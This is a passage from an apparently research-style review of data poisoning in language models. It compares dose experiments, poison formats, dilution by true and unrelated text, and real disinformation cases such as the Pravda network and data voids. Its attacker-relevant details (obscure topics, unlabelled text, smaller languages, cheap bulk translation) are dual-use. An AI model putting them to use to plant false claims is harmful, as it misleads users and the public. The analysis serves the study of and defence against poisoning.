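The ceiling weakens the evidence in the lower half of the table. From about 2.6 million tokens upwards, the shift barely changes with dose. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model got 20 times as much poison as the smallest but shifted by about the same amount. Two models near the ceiling will shift by similar amounts whether count or share determines the effect, so the agreement between the models given 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens adds little to the agreement at the lower dose.

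It isn't clear why the ceiling is so far below 100%. Models may learn to prefer a product for some of its qualities but not others, or their preference may hardly change for one of the three brand pairs. The scores are averaged over all three pairs, so they can't be used to tell these possibilities apart.

Another possibility is that there was very little text to dilute the poison. Many web pages mention Boeing or Airbus, but far fewer compare them. The next table shows what the poison's share of the relevant text would be for the two models trained on about 250,000 poisoned tokens, under different assumptions about how common such comparisons are.

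| Clean tokens that compare the two brands | Topic share, 65-million-parameter model | Topic share, 709-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 9% |

If one token in a million belongs to a comparison, the poison far outweighs the competing text in both models' training data. Topic share then hardly differs between the models, and both theories predict that they will match. If the figure is one in 10,000, topic share falls from 50% in one model to 9% in the other, and the match is strong evidence against dilution. One in 10,000 seems high for direct comparisons of two carmakers, though not for text that mentions either company. How much this experiment can tell us about the dilution formula therefore depends on which documents count as competing, the same choice that made the formula hard to apply to Renault's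 vans.

Scarce competing text would fit the repaired formula, in which count decides the outcome on obscure topics. The formula's constant would also explain why a model might favour the attacker's choice only 63 to 65% of the time even when almost all of its relevant text was poison.

Even plentiful clean text about brands may not consistently oppose the poison. Some reviewers prefer Citroën and others Renault, and the clean models scored between 52.1% and 55.3%, close to an even split. Averaging over three pairs can hide strong preferences in opposite directions, but if the clean text is divided, part of it supports the attacker. Diluting the poison with such text moves the model back towards indifference. Text about Everest opposes a false comparison much more strongly, since almost every page that compares its height with Mont Blanc's gives the same answer. Graf and colleagues planted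 no false facts, and Zhang and colleagues planted theirs at only one dose, so neither group tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters more when the clean text clearly favours one side.

The test set is also small. Each model is tested on three pairs with 20 prompts each, so a complete reversal on two of the 60 prompts moves the average by 3.3 points. The smooth rise across 15 combinations of size and dose suggests that chance didn't dominate the results before fine-tuning. But all 15 use the same three pairs, and three other pairs might have produced a different curve.

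Some evidence from fine-tuning points the other way. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes attacks that make a model favor a person or institution, such as the Catholic Church. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. The post concludes that success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their absolute number. But the comparison only doubles the dataset, at a poison share of 40%. If 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the maximum effect, adding 2,000 more would have made no difference even if the absolute number matters. A stronger test would keep the 2,000 poisoned examples and add clean ones.

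### What remains after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned their models to act as assistants and repeated the test. The planted preferences became much weaker, especially in the larger models.

| Parameters | Clean score | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 56.5% | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 55.1% | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 54.8% | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
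| 709 million | 53.5% | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 51.3% | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Models given similar numbers of poisoned tokens also no longer had similar shifts. With 2.6 million poisoned tokens, the 65-million-parameter model kept a shift of 7.4 points, while the 709-million-parameter model kept 2.7 points with slightly more poisoned tokens. With about 250,000 poisoned tokens, the shifts were 5.5 and 1.5 points, respectively.

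Dilution taking effect late does not seem to explain those differences, although the larger model did train on more clean text. If dilution were responsible, much more poison in the same corpus should have left a stronger preference, but in the larger models the dose no longer matters. Raising the poison a hundredfold in the 709-million-parameter model changes its final shift from 1.5 points to 0.9, with 2.7 at a dose in between. These remaining shifts are also small enough that a couple of test prompts could account for them.

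Part of the drop may come from a change in the test. Graf and colleagues prompted each model in the format of its poisoned training data before fine-tuning, and in the fine-tuned assistant's chat format afterwards. A model could still express the planted preference in text that looks like a comment section but not in a chat, either because it lost the preference there or because it never had it there. Larger models may be better at keeping the two contexts apart. Testing the fine-tuned models in the original format would show how much of the preference remained in the parameters.

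The researchers also compared three ways of writing the poison. One version labels the speakers as user and assistant, another marks the question and answer with Q and A, and the third has no labels. Before fine-tuning, all three produced shifts of 17.4 to 20.7 points at the 0.1% dose. These shifts are all close to the ceiling, so it's impossible to tell from them whether one format would work better at a low dose. After fine-tuning, the results were as follows.

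| Parameters | User and assistant labels | Q and A labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Unlabelled text left the strongest preference in the two smallest models and almost none in the two largest. This fits the idea that larger models tie a preference more closely to the kind of text it came from, because unlabelled prose looks least like a chat. But the differences in the largest models are only two or three points, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern held up, an attacker would face a trade-off, because comments with speaker labels would work better on large models but are easy for a developer to filter out.

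The effect of poisoning doesn't always fade as models get larger. Hu and colleagues found, in at least one test of a triggered backdoor, that larger models showed the planted behaviour more often after fine-tuning. For beliefs, the result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with fading, because their models had up to 7 billion parameters and still showed a consistent bias after two stages of post-training.

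The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues used 28 to 52 million poisoned tokens, which left almost no trace in their largest models. Even if those tokens covered all three brand pairs, that is an average of at least nine million per pair. Zhang and colleagues used only about one million per comparison, and their clean corpus was larger. The two groups' post-training could differ in ways that matter, such as the number of examples or the share that involve comparisons.

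The form of the poison is another possible explanation. Dialogues in five chat formats, covering 100 different comparisons, could teach a model that assistants in general have these preferences, while exchanges in a single format about one or a few pairs of brands may teach it only how such exchanges usually go. Wan and colleagues saw a similar benefit from variety in their fine-tuning attack. One test would be to rewrite the Boeing and Airbus exchanges in all five chat formats, keep the number of poisoned tokens fixed, and see whether the preference then survives fine-tuning in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

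## Experiments that vary the mix of true and false statements

Most web pages about Boeing don't say whether its planes are better than Airbus's, so the brand experiments included little text that clearly contradicted the poison. Churina and colleagues tested false statements that competed directly with true ones. They started with models that already knew a set of simple facts and trained them further on a mixture of true and false statements about those facts. The models gave false answers more often as the false part of the mixture grew, but the true part shrank at the same time.

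### True and false versions of 52 facts

Churina and colleagues drew most of their facts from a list of general knowledge questions that psychologists use, and added some from mathematics, chemistry and translation. They paired each fact with a plausible wrong answer, such as okapi instead of zebra, Marseille instead of Paris, or 8 as the square root of 49. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed the wrong answers and a researcher checked them. The team had the true and false versions of each fact written in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose. They collected 212 facts but trained on only 52 to save money.

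The models came from the open Qwen2.5 family and had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In separate runs, false statements made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the new training text. The rest consisted of true statements of the same 52 facts, with no unrelated text, so the poison's corpus share equaled its topic share.

At 10% poison, the models favoured the false answer on 5 to 9% of questions, at 50% on 27 to 33%, and at 90% and above on over 55%. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gave much higher rates: 21 to 28% at the lowest ratio and 79 to 91% at the two highest. The ratios rank in the same order in both versions, but the gap between the rates is so large that neither version reliably shows how much poison it takes to flip a given number of facts. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

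The format of the question also mattered. For the fact that hockey players hit a puck, the false answer "ball" appeared at 10% poison when the model had to complete a sentence, but only at 90% in a multiple-choice question and 100% in a direct question.

At 10% poison, 8% of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies were false, 64% were correct, and 28% were ambiguous, giving neither answer. Excluding the ambiguous replies, 11% were false, which is close to the poison's share of the text. This closeness could easily be luck, since 8% of 52 facts is only about four.

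Churina and colleagues describe the flips as abrupt, with long plateaus in which a model keeps the true answer. But a log-probability gap that narrowed steadily would produce the same pattern, because the preference changes only when the gap crosses zero. The regular checkpoints were also a tenth of a run apart, so a switch between two of them could have taken more than 1,000 training steps.

Under full poisoning, they put the first visible shift at about 100,000 tokens, which they equate with 1,000 steps. These two figures don't match. Each step used four texts of up to 256 tokens, so 1,000 steps would total 100,000 tokens only if the texts averaged 25 tokens, and most of their published examples are much longer. The total for 1,000 steps is probably several hundred thousand tokens. Some facts flipped sooner. After 100 steps of full poisoning, or about eight texts per fact, the 7-billion-parameter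 model answered that 5 × 6 is 25.

### Comparing runs at the same poison count

Every run lasted between about 11,300 and 11,800 steps, so moving from 10% to 100% poison multiplied the number of false texts by ten and removed all the true ones. The final results can therefore be explained equally well by the number of false texts or by their share. In a workshop abstract, Churina and colleagues list the total number of poisoned tokens among the things they varied, but the full paper has no results in which that total changes while the ratio stays fixed.

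The checkpoints avoid part of this problem. A tenth of the way through the run with 100% poison, the model had trained on about as many false texts as the model with 10% poison had by the end of its run. The table compares checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, assuming that each of the four sequences in a step held one text. The last column shows the logit of the true answer's first token minus that of the false answer's first token, averaged over all 52 facts. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

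| Poison ratio | Training step | False texts | True texts | Average lead of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,310 | 4,500 | 40,700 | about +3 to +4 |
| 100% | 1,161 | 4,600 | 0 | −4.8 |
| 50% | 5,825 | 11,650 | 11,650 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 11,650 | 23,300 | 23,300 | −1.5 |
| 100% | 11,610 | 46,400 | 0 | −7.3 |

When the model trained on about 4,500 false texts and 40,700 true ones, the true answer stayed well ahead, but it fell well behind when the model trained on about the same number of false texts and no true ones. Even 23,300 false texts did less harm alongside an equal number of true ones than 4,600 did alone. These results are evidence against the idea that the number of false texts alone determines the outcome. That number still had some effect when the ratio was constant, since the false answer's lead grew between the two checkpoints of the run with 50% false texts and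 between those of the run with 100%.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters, confounds the comparison. It was near its peak at step 1,161 and had fallen almost to zero by the end of each run, so late texts in the 10% run had less influence than early texts in the 100% run. This alone is unlikely to have reversed the sign, but it could account for part of the difference. Because all the clean text was about the same facts, the comparison also can't show whether unrelated text would have protected the true answers equally well.

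The training was also much narrower than a normal update, with hundreds of texts about each of 52 facts. A 3-billion-parameter control model trained only on the true statements had lost 15 to 17 percentage points on the HellaSwag test of common sense by late in training. The poisoned models of that size averaged 12 to 16 points below the original. The comparison suggests that the narrow training would have caused this damage even without false statements, although Churina and colleagues blame the poison.

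### Where the false answer appears inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces token scores. Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final scoring step to the output of every earlier layer. This let them compare the scores of the two competing answers at each of the 36 layers of the 3-billion-parameter model.

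When at least half the texts were false, the model shifted towards the false answer mainly in the last third of its layers. For example, when asked which animal runs fastest, the poisoned model favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" until about layer 28, but "tiger" led by 11.5 at the final layer. With 10% poison, the true answer stayed ahead on average in all layers. Results for individual facts varied widely, and on the zebra question the model turned towards "okapi" as early as layer 9.

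The late swing suggests that the false statements changed how the model selects an answer more than they erased the facts it had learned. This evidence is weak, because earlier layers may not represent an answer in the form that the final scoring step requires. A near-zero score in the middle layers may only mean that the technique can't decode them.

### Dilution by unrelated text

Almost all the text in a real corpus is unrelated to the poisoned question. In Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, unrelated text kept small models from learning facts that no training text contradicted.

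They also found that the number of biographies matters in one range of mixing ratios and their share of the training data in another. They measured how many training steps a 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a fixed accuracy at different values of r, the biographies' share. For r between 0.8 and 0.4, the number of steps grew linearly with 1/r. Halving the share roughly doubled the training time, so the model needed about the same number of biographies in total, as the count hypothesis predicts. Below 0.4, the number of steps grew faster than linearly, and at 0.25 the model needed more than twice as many as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

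The threshold also depends on model size. The lowest frequency f at which a model of M parameters learned a biography followed

f ∝ M^(−1.15)

They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, whose larger versions could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects.

Under this law, the minimum number of appearances is f times the corpus size. If developers increase the corpus in proportion to the model, that number scales as M^(−1.15) × M = M^(−0.15), so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 30% fewer appearances. A threshold based purely on corpus share would therefore look like a nearly constant count in any experiment that scales model and corpus together. This could explain the close match between small and large models in the brand experiments when the results are reinterpreted by poison count.

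Growing the corpus while keeping the model the same size can distinguish the two explanations. If the poisoned documents' share of the corpus decides the outcome, the number needed should grow with the corpus. Souly and colleagues saw almost no such growth in their backdoor runs at a fixed model size. A single false claim is closer to the backdoor in how much a model has to learn, but like the biographies, it is something users ask about in ordinary words.

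Adding unrelated text to fine-tuning data can also make models adopt false facts less, at least in some models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a fixed 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, mixed with up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model adopted the claims noticeably less as the amount of web text increased. The effect was much weaker in two other small models.

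Forgetting is a second possible explanation for dilution. If a model partly forgets a claim between appearances, the spacing of those appearances matters as well as their number. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted paraphrases of four invented texts into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, and kept adjusting the number of paraphrases so that the model's knowledge followed a set target. For the model to learn one text robustly, its paraphrases had to make up roughly 0.003% of the training data. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that would be 3 million tokens, about seven times the size of the 250-document backdoor. The experiment used a single model and corpus, so it can't show whether the percentage or the 3 million tokens would hold for a larger model or corpus.

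How much a model forgets depends on the training that follows. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked documents that an OLMo 2 model trained on only once. By the end of training, 21% of the peak effect remained for the earliest documents and 82% for the latest. Early and late documents were still equally detectable, because the model trained on the early ones when the learning rate was high, so they had a larger effect at first. The form of later text also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, models trained on ten further facts could still use an earlier one 44 to 48% of the time if the new facts were presented as varied examples, but only 8 to 9% if they were presented as repeated statements.

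### A design that would separate the hypotheses

An experiment has to vary the number of false documents and the number of true ones independently. The simplest version uses a fixed model size and invented facts, so that the original web text contains nothing about them. For each fact, the experimenter adds m false documents and t true ones, replacing unrelated text to keep the corpus the same length.

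Suppose that with 2,500 true documents, the model gives the false answer 9%, 50% and 91% of the time as the number of false documents increases tenfold at each step. Both hypotheses can explain these results, but they predict different results when the number of true documents also increases tenfold.

| False documents | 2,500 true documents | 25,000 true documents, if count decides | 25,000 true documents, if topic share decides |
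|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 25,000 | 91% | 91% | 50% |

The corpus stays the same size throughout this grid, so the effect of the number of poisoned documents can't be separated from the effect of their share of the corpus. A second stage starts from the middle cell, with 2,500 documents on each side, and enlarges the corpus in three ways while keeping the model the same size.

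| Change to the corpus | Count decides | Corpus share decides | Topic share decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much unrelated text | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| Ten times as much clean text of every kind, including the true documents | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Ten times as much of everything, including the false documents | 91% | 50% | 50% |

Each hypothesis predicts a different column. The real answer may well lie between them, and a regression could then estimate how much each quantity matters. With u unrelated documents, the log-odds of the false answer would be

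log(P / (1 − P)) = k + a·log m − c·log t − d·log u

If only the count matters, c and d are both zero. If only topic share matters, c equals a and d is zero. If only corpus share matters, d is about equal to a and c is close to zero. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the coefficients change with scale.

The experimenter should record probabilities as well as preference scores. One pretraining run can test many facts, each in a different cell of the design, as *Train Once, Answer All* proposes for pretraining experiments in general. But the facts would need to be few and varied enough that the model doesn't learn to be wrong about everything.

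### Parts of the grid that researchers have run

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training Qwen2.5 models on short sentences about the capitals of 43 countries, with 465 true sentences per country. For 11 of the countries, they kept the true sentences and added false ones, such as one that names Berlin as the capital of France.

With 500 false sentences per country, a topic share of 52%, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters favoured the false capital in 54.5% of direct comparisons. With 1,000 false sentences, a share of 68%, they favoured it every time. This suggests that the share matters, since the preference shifted near the point where true and false sentences were equal in number. The number of true sentences never changed, so a threshold at around 500 false sentences would also explain the results, but it would be a coincidence for it to fall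 at that point.

The log-probabilities make the coincidence look less likely. After the smaller model trained on true sentences alone, the log-probability of the true capital was higher than that of the false one by 16 to 18 natural-log units per token. After training with 500 false sentences, the false capital led by an average of about 0.1. The dilution formula with equal weights predicts log(500/465), or 0.07. This is an unusually direct check of the formula, and the conditions were ideal for it because the true and false sentences used the same templates.

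The original pretraining data surely contained far more than 465 statements that Paris is the capital of France, but they seem to have had almost no effect against later text. So in continued pretraining, the competing evidence that matters may be mostly the true text in the new corpus, and an attacker who poisons an update may not need to outnumber the true statements on the whole web.

In one run per model, Tian and Rizoiu removed the true sentences about the target countries and kept the 1,000 false ones. The direct comparisons already favoured the false capital every time with the true sentences present, so removing them could not increase that result. The second measure was a guessing game in which a fixed rule picks a capital from the model's yes-or-no answers. Without the true sentences, poisoning switched 4.2% of the smaller model's games from the true to the false capital, beyond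 the switching seen between clean models, compared with 8.9% when the true sentences were present. With only one run per model, that difference may be noise, but it gives no sign that the true sentences reduced the effect of poisoning on the game.

Other experiments cover smaller parts of the grid:

- *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) varied only the number of false documents, for 40 false facts in Qwen3-8B. The belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.
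- *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) raised the number of exposures at a constant mix by repeating the same corpus 100 times. A small Llama model's recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.
- *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) fixed the total at 40 sentences per person and changed how many supported each of two candidate answers. Preferences followed the mix in all nine runs, about ten times as strongly in one model as in another. As in the work of Churina and colleagues, count and share moved together.

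Clarke and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, but they studied traits tied to a name. Their results fit neither hypothesis. With 30,000 number lists, the model answered in German most often (58.7% of the time) when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all of them were. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. In the experiment with old bird names, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total constant reduced the share of a Gemma model's replies that showed the trait from 77.3% to 7.7%. Adding true text should be less likely to strengthen an untriggered claim, which isn't tied to a name.

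None of these experiments keeps a fixed set of false documents in a pretraining corpus and adds increasing numbers of true ones about the same fact. The nearest substitute is Churina and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints from continued pretraining on 52 facts, during which the learning rate changed.

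## Well-documented topics and obscure ones

Models learn from much more true text about some topics than about others. For example, far more people write about Nvidia than about Lattice Semiconductor, a smaller chipmaker. If the effect of poison depends on its share of the text about a topic, the same number of false documents should do more harm to a model's answers about Lattice. The harm should be equal for both companies if only the number of false documents matters.

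### One altered fact about a famous or an obscure topic

*Swallowing the Poison Pills* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2025) compares well-known topics with obscure ones from the same field, using ten pairs. The researchers judged how well known each topic was by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They collected true texts about each topic and changed a single fact, always to the same false value. In one example, they changed Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990. Other versions moved its headquarters to Sacramento or replaced its founder Jensen Huang with Lisa Su. The researchers reworded, shortened and expanded the altered texts, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned finished chat models on up to 250 of these samples.

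With 200 poisoned samples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's error rate on the altered facts rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. An attack on an obscure topic needed about 40% fewer samples to do the same damage. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than a point.

The direction of this gap fits the topic-share prediction, but the size doesn't. If an obscure topic needs 40% fewer samples, a well-known one needs about 1.7 times as many. If pretraining text about Nvidia is ten times as common as text about Lattice, the topic-share prediction would be that attacking Nvidia takes ten times as many samples. The real ratio is unknown, because searches and page views count readers, not training documents, but a ratio as low as 1.7 seems unlikely for companies so different in fame.

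The order of training may explain why the gap between famous and obscure topics is small. The fine-tuning data didn't include true versions of the altered facts, so only the model's earlier training countered the false claims about Nvidia. Under the frequency formula, ten times as much true text adds about 2.3 to the true answer's lead in log-probability. If every poisoned sample reduces that lead by roughly the same amount, the attacker needs a fixed number of extra samples, not ten times as many. If the false documents were instead mixed into pretraining, the model would see true ones alongside them throughout, and the gap could be much larger.

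Peng and colleagues also mixed the poison with general Wikipedia text, at 49 or 99 clean samples for each poisoned one. They call their findings robust to this dilution because obscure topics remained more vulnerable, but the damage shrank. At 99 to 1, errors on well-known topics rose by at most about 20 points, even with 250 poisoned samples. Since the clean text was general, this suggests that unrelated text can weaken an attack too, at least in fine-tuning.

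### Other explanations for the gap

A model may have learned the obscure facts less well. If it gives Lattice's true founding year only slightly more probability than some other year, almost any disturbance will produce an error. The score counts every wrong answer, whether or not it is the planted one, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned the planted date from one that has only forgotten the true date. Texts with scattered random errors also did considerable damage. In the 99-to-1 mixture, the consistent false fact did 32.8% more damage than these texts on well-known topics and 65.4% more on obscure ones.

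Peng and colleagues prefer an explanation based on redundancy, in which a model stores a frequently repeated fact in several overlapping ways, so some copies survive an attack. In support, they found that the increase in errors was larger in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models than in the 70- and 72-billion-parameter ones, by 37.2% for well-known topics and 63.6% for obscure ones. Models that developers had compressed by removing parameters or training a smaller copy were also more vulnerable than the originals, by 17.6% and 25.5%.

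Weak initial learning would explain these results just as well, since a smaller or compressed model probably knows less about Lattice before the attack. A fairer test would match famous and obscure facts on how strongly the model prefers the true answer before poisoning. If the gap persisted, redundancy would be a better explanation.

The number of related facts may also matter. A model has learned many connections between Nvidia, its products and its competitors, and these may help it recover a fact that the poison has damaged. When Peng and colleagues poisoned facts about Nvidia and a related well-known company such as AMD together, the damage was 26.1% greater than from poisoning Nvidia alone. Obscure topics showed no such effect. Errors also spread through these connections. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, errors about AMD had risen by about 15. Obscure topics are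 easier to poison, but the errors spread less. An attack that raised errors on one obscure topic by 65 points raised errors on related topics by less than 7.5.

### Data voids

Researchers who study search engines use the term "data void" for a question on which little reliable text exists. The term comes from work by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who described how propagandists exploit searches that return few good results. In a data void, a small number of false pages can make up a large share of the text on the topic.

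Voids can arise even on famous subjects. Thousands of journalists cover the war in Ukraine, but perhaps none has written about a rumour that began yesterday in one village.

A false claim about a very obscure topic may be easy to plant through search but hard to plant through training. A search engine that finds only three pages on a question may pass all three to the chatbot, so one false page can be enough. In training, the claim must still appear a minimum number of times, even if nothing contradicts it.

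### The Pravda network

The best-known real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, audited its effect on chatbots for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. According to the audit's full text in the AI Incident Database, the network covers 49 countries from about 150 web domains and mostly republishes material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic commentators. Few people read it, and one of its English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. Partly for this reason, researchers suspect that the network is aimed at AI systems, a tactic the American Sunlight Project named "LLM grooming".

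NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one phrased as if by a user who wanted to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it, and the rest did neither.

The 33% figure measures how often chatbots repeated these claims, and the network's influence is probably smaller. About 151 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. So at least 95 answers repeated a claim without citing the network. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources, but chatbots could also have found the claims on the other sites that the network copies from. NewsGuard also counted an answer as a repetition if it gave the claim with a caveat urging caution.

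The answers that cited the network are much more likely to have come from retrieval than from training data. One answer named an article dated February 20, 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on March 6. A developer couldn't have collected that article, pretrained a model on it and released the model in two weeks. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network's target as "retrieved data", although they explain grooming mainly as saturating training data.

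### Seeding or missing information

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much less alarming result. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times from each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Only four answers cited the network to support a false claim.

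The number of citations depended heavily on the question. Five questions from NewsGuard produced 14 citations, and five that closely matched very specific Pravda stories produced 20. Three questions about broad claims that reputable outlets had often debunked produced none. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so the pattern may partly reflect one company's search system.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids caused the errors and find little evidence of grooming. They reason that successful grooming should produce citations across all kinds of questions. But if a false claim's influence depends on its share of the text on a topic, mass seeding would work on obscure questions and fail on well-covered ones, which is the pattern they found. A data void explains why the chatbot found so little reliable text, but someone still had to publish the unreliable text. An article in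 Lawfare describes data voids and grooming working together, with a claim spreading across fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

The way the network operates gives them a better argument. It translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it doesn't appear to target voids. But because it publishes millions of articles, some will address questions that nobody else has written about, even if it doesn't seek them out.

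Voids can also close when reliable coverage appears. Six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard audited repeated the claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. Nearly seven weeks after the audit appeared, none of the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested cited the Pravda network on this claim, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. In November 2025 a commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) tested the claim again, and both ChatGPT and Copilot labelled it false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard had asked why the ban happened, which invites a wrong answer, so the wording may explain some of the change. But fact-checks and reports about the audit had also given search engines reliable pages to return.

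### Newer audits

Later audits give very different figures, largely because they use different questions and count different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or links to relevant sources in 18% of answers, according to Riddle Russia's summary. Questions about NATO and peace talks produced such links much more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. All these subjects are well known, so a subject's fame is a poor guide to whether a particular question about it falls into a data void.

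In July 2026 the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In one case, a Mistral model retrieved the foundation's own article and used it as the source to confirm a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power plants.

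The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). The researchers deliberately chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated such claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. An answer could count as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and noted that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about a fifth of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about a third).

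One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. The claim was only weeks old and both models were searching the web, so their answers probably did not come from training.

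GDI also repeated some searches with 191 known sites blocked. The block reduced the number of answers featuring those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers without the block and 13 with it, which suggests that the same claims were available elsewhere. The sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

GDI asked only about voids, so its 70% figure doesn't measure the effect of a void. To measure that, an auditor would also have to test the same models, with the same wording, on similarly plausible false claims about well-covered questions. Alyukov and colleagues come closest to this comparison, using three broad claims.

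### Has the network reached training data?

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build training corpora, and reports further signs that models have ingested them. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the network. If a collection that size contained all 3.6 million of the network's articles from 2024, they would make up about 0.012% of it.

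The network's articles make up a small share of the corpus, but they could be close to 100% of the text about a story that only the network and its sources carry. They would be a very small share of the text on a question like who invaded Ukraine in 2022. Seeding on this scale could therefore have placed many minor falsehoods in models without changing their answers on the main facts of the war.

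The chatbot audits can't settle whether models learned the network's false claims during training. To test this, researchers would need to switch search off and ask about claims that the network published well before the model's training cutoff. They would also need to ask about similar false claims that the network never published, because a model can guess wrongly about an obscure event without having learned anything false about it.

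### An invented disease

A made-up topic is the extreme case of a data void. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes how a researcher invented a skin condition called bixonimania to test AI systems. Several popular chatbots treated it as a real condition that could explain sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time.

Before the hoax became known, nobody had reason to write that bixonimania isn't real. For questions that named the disease, the false text therefore had a topic share of 100%. A handful of pages would be enough to mislead a chatbot that searches the web, but probably too few to teach a model about the disease in pretraining, unless other sites had copied them many times.

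A chatbot might also describe an unfamiliar disease because the question implies that it exists. To check for this, a tester could ask about another invented disease whose name appears nowhere on the web. If the chatbot describes that one too, the planted pages may not have caused its first answer.

The amount of true information competing with the false pages depends on how a question is worded. No true pages compete to answer "What is bixonimania?", but a great many answer "Why are my eyes sore after using a screen?" with ordinary causes such as eye strain. If a chatbot suggested bixonimania despite those pages, when given only the symptoms, that would be stronger evidence of a successful attack than if it repeated a definition. Similarly, an attacker promoting a little-known brand faces less competition on questions that name the brand than on questions that don't.

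News coverage has since supplied the missing evidence against the hoax. A search for the name can now return articles explaining that someone made it up, and future training data will contain them too.

### Smaller languages

An attacker may also find a void by switching languages. Suppose the web has 10,000 reliable pages on some question in English and 20 in Irish. If the attacker publishes 100 false pages in each language, they make up 1% of the English pages on the question and 83% of the Irish ones. Machine translation makes the Irish pages almost as cheap to produce as the English ones, and the Pravda network already publishes in Irish and Finnish.

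How much this helps in training depends on whether the model learns facts separately in each language. If it shares most factual knowledge between languages, the English pages also compete with the Irish poison, and the poison's effective share is closer to 1% than to 83%. The poison may also never reach the model. The data pipeline that Graf and colleagues examined keeps only pages that a classifier rates as more than 65% likely to be English. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who want to serve smaller languages and can't discard much of the text in them.

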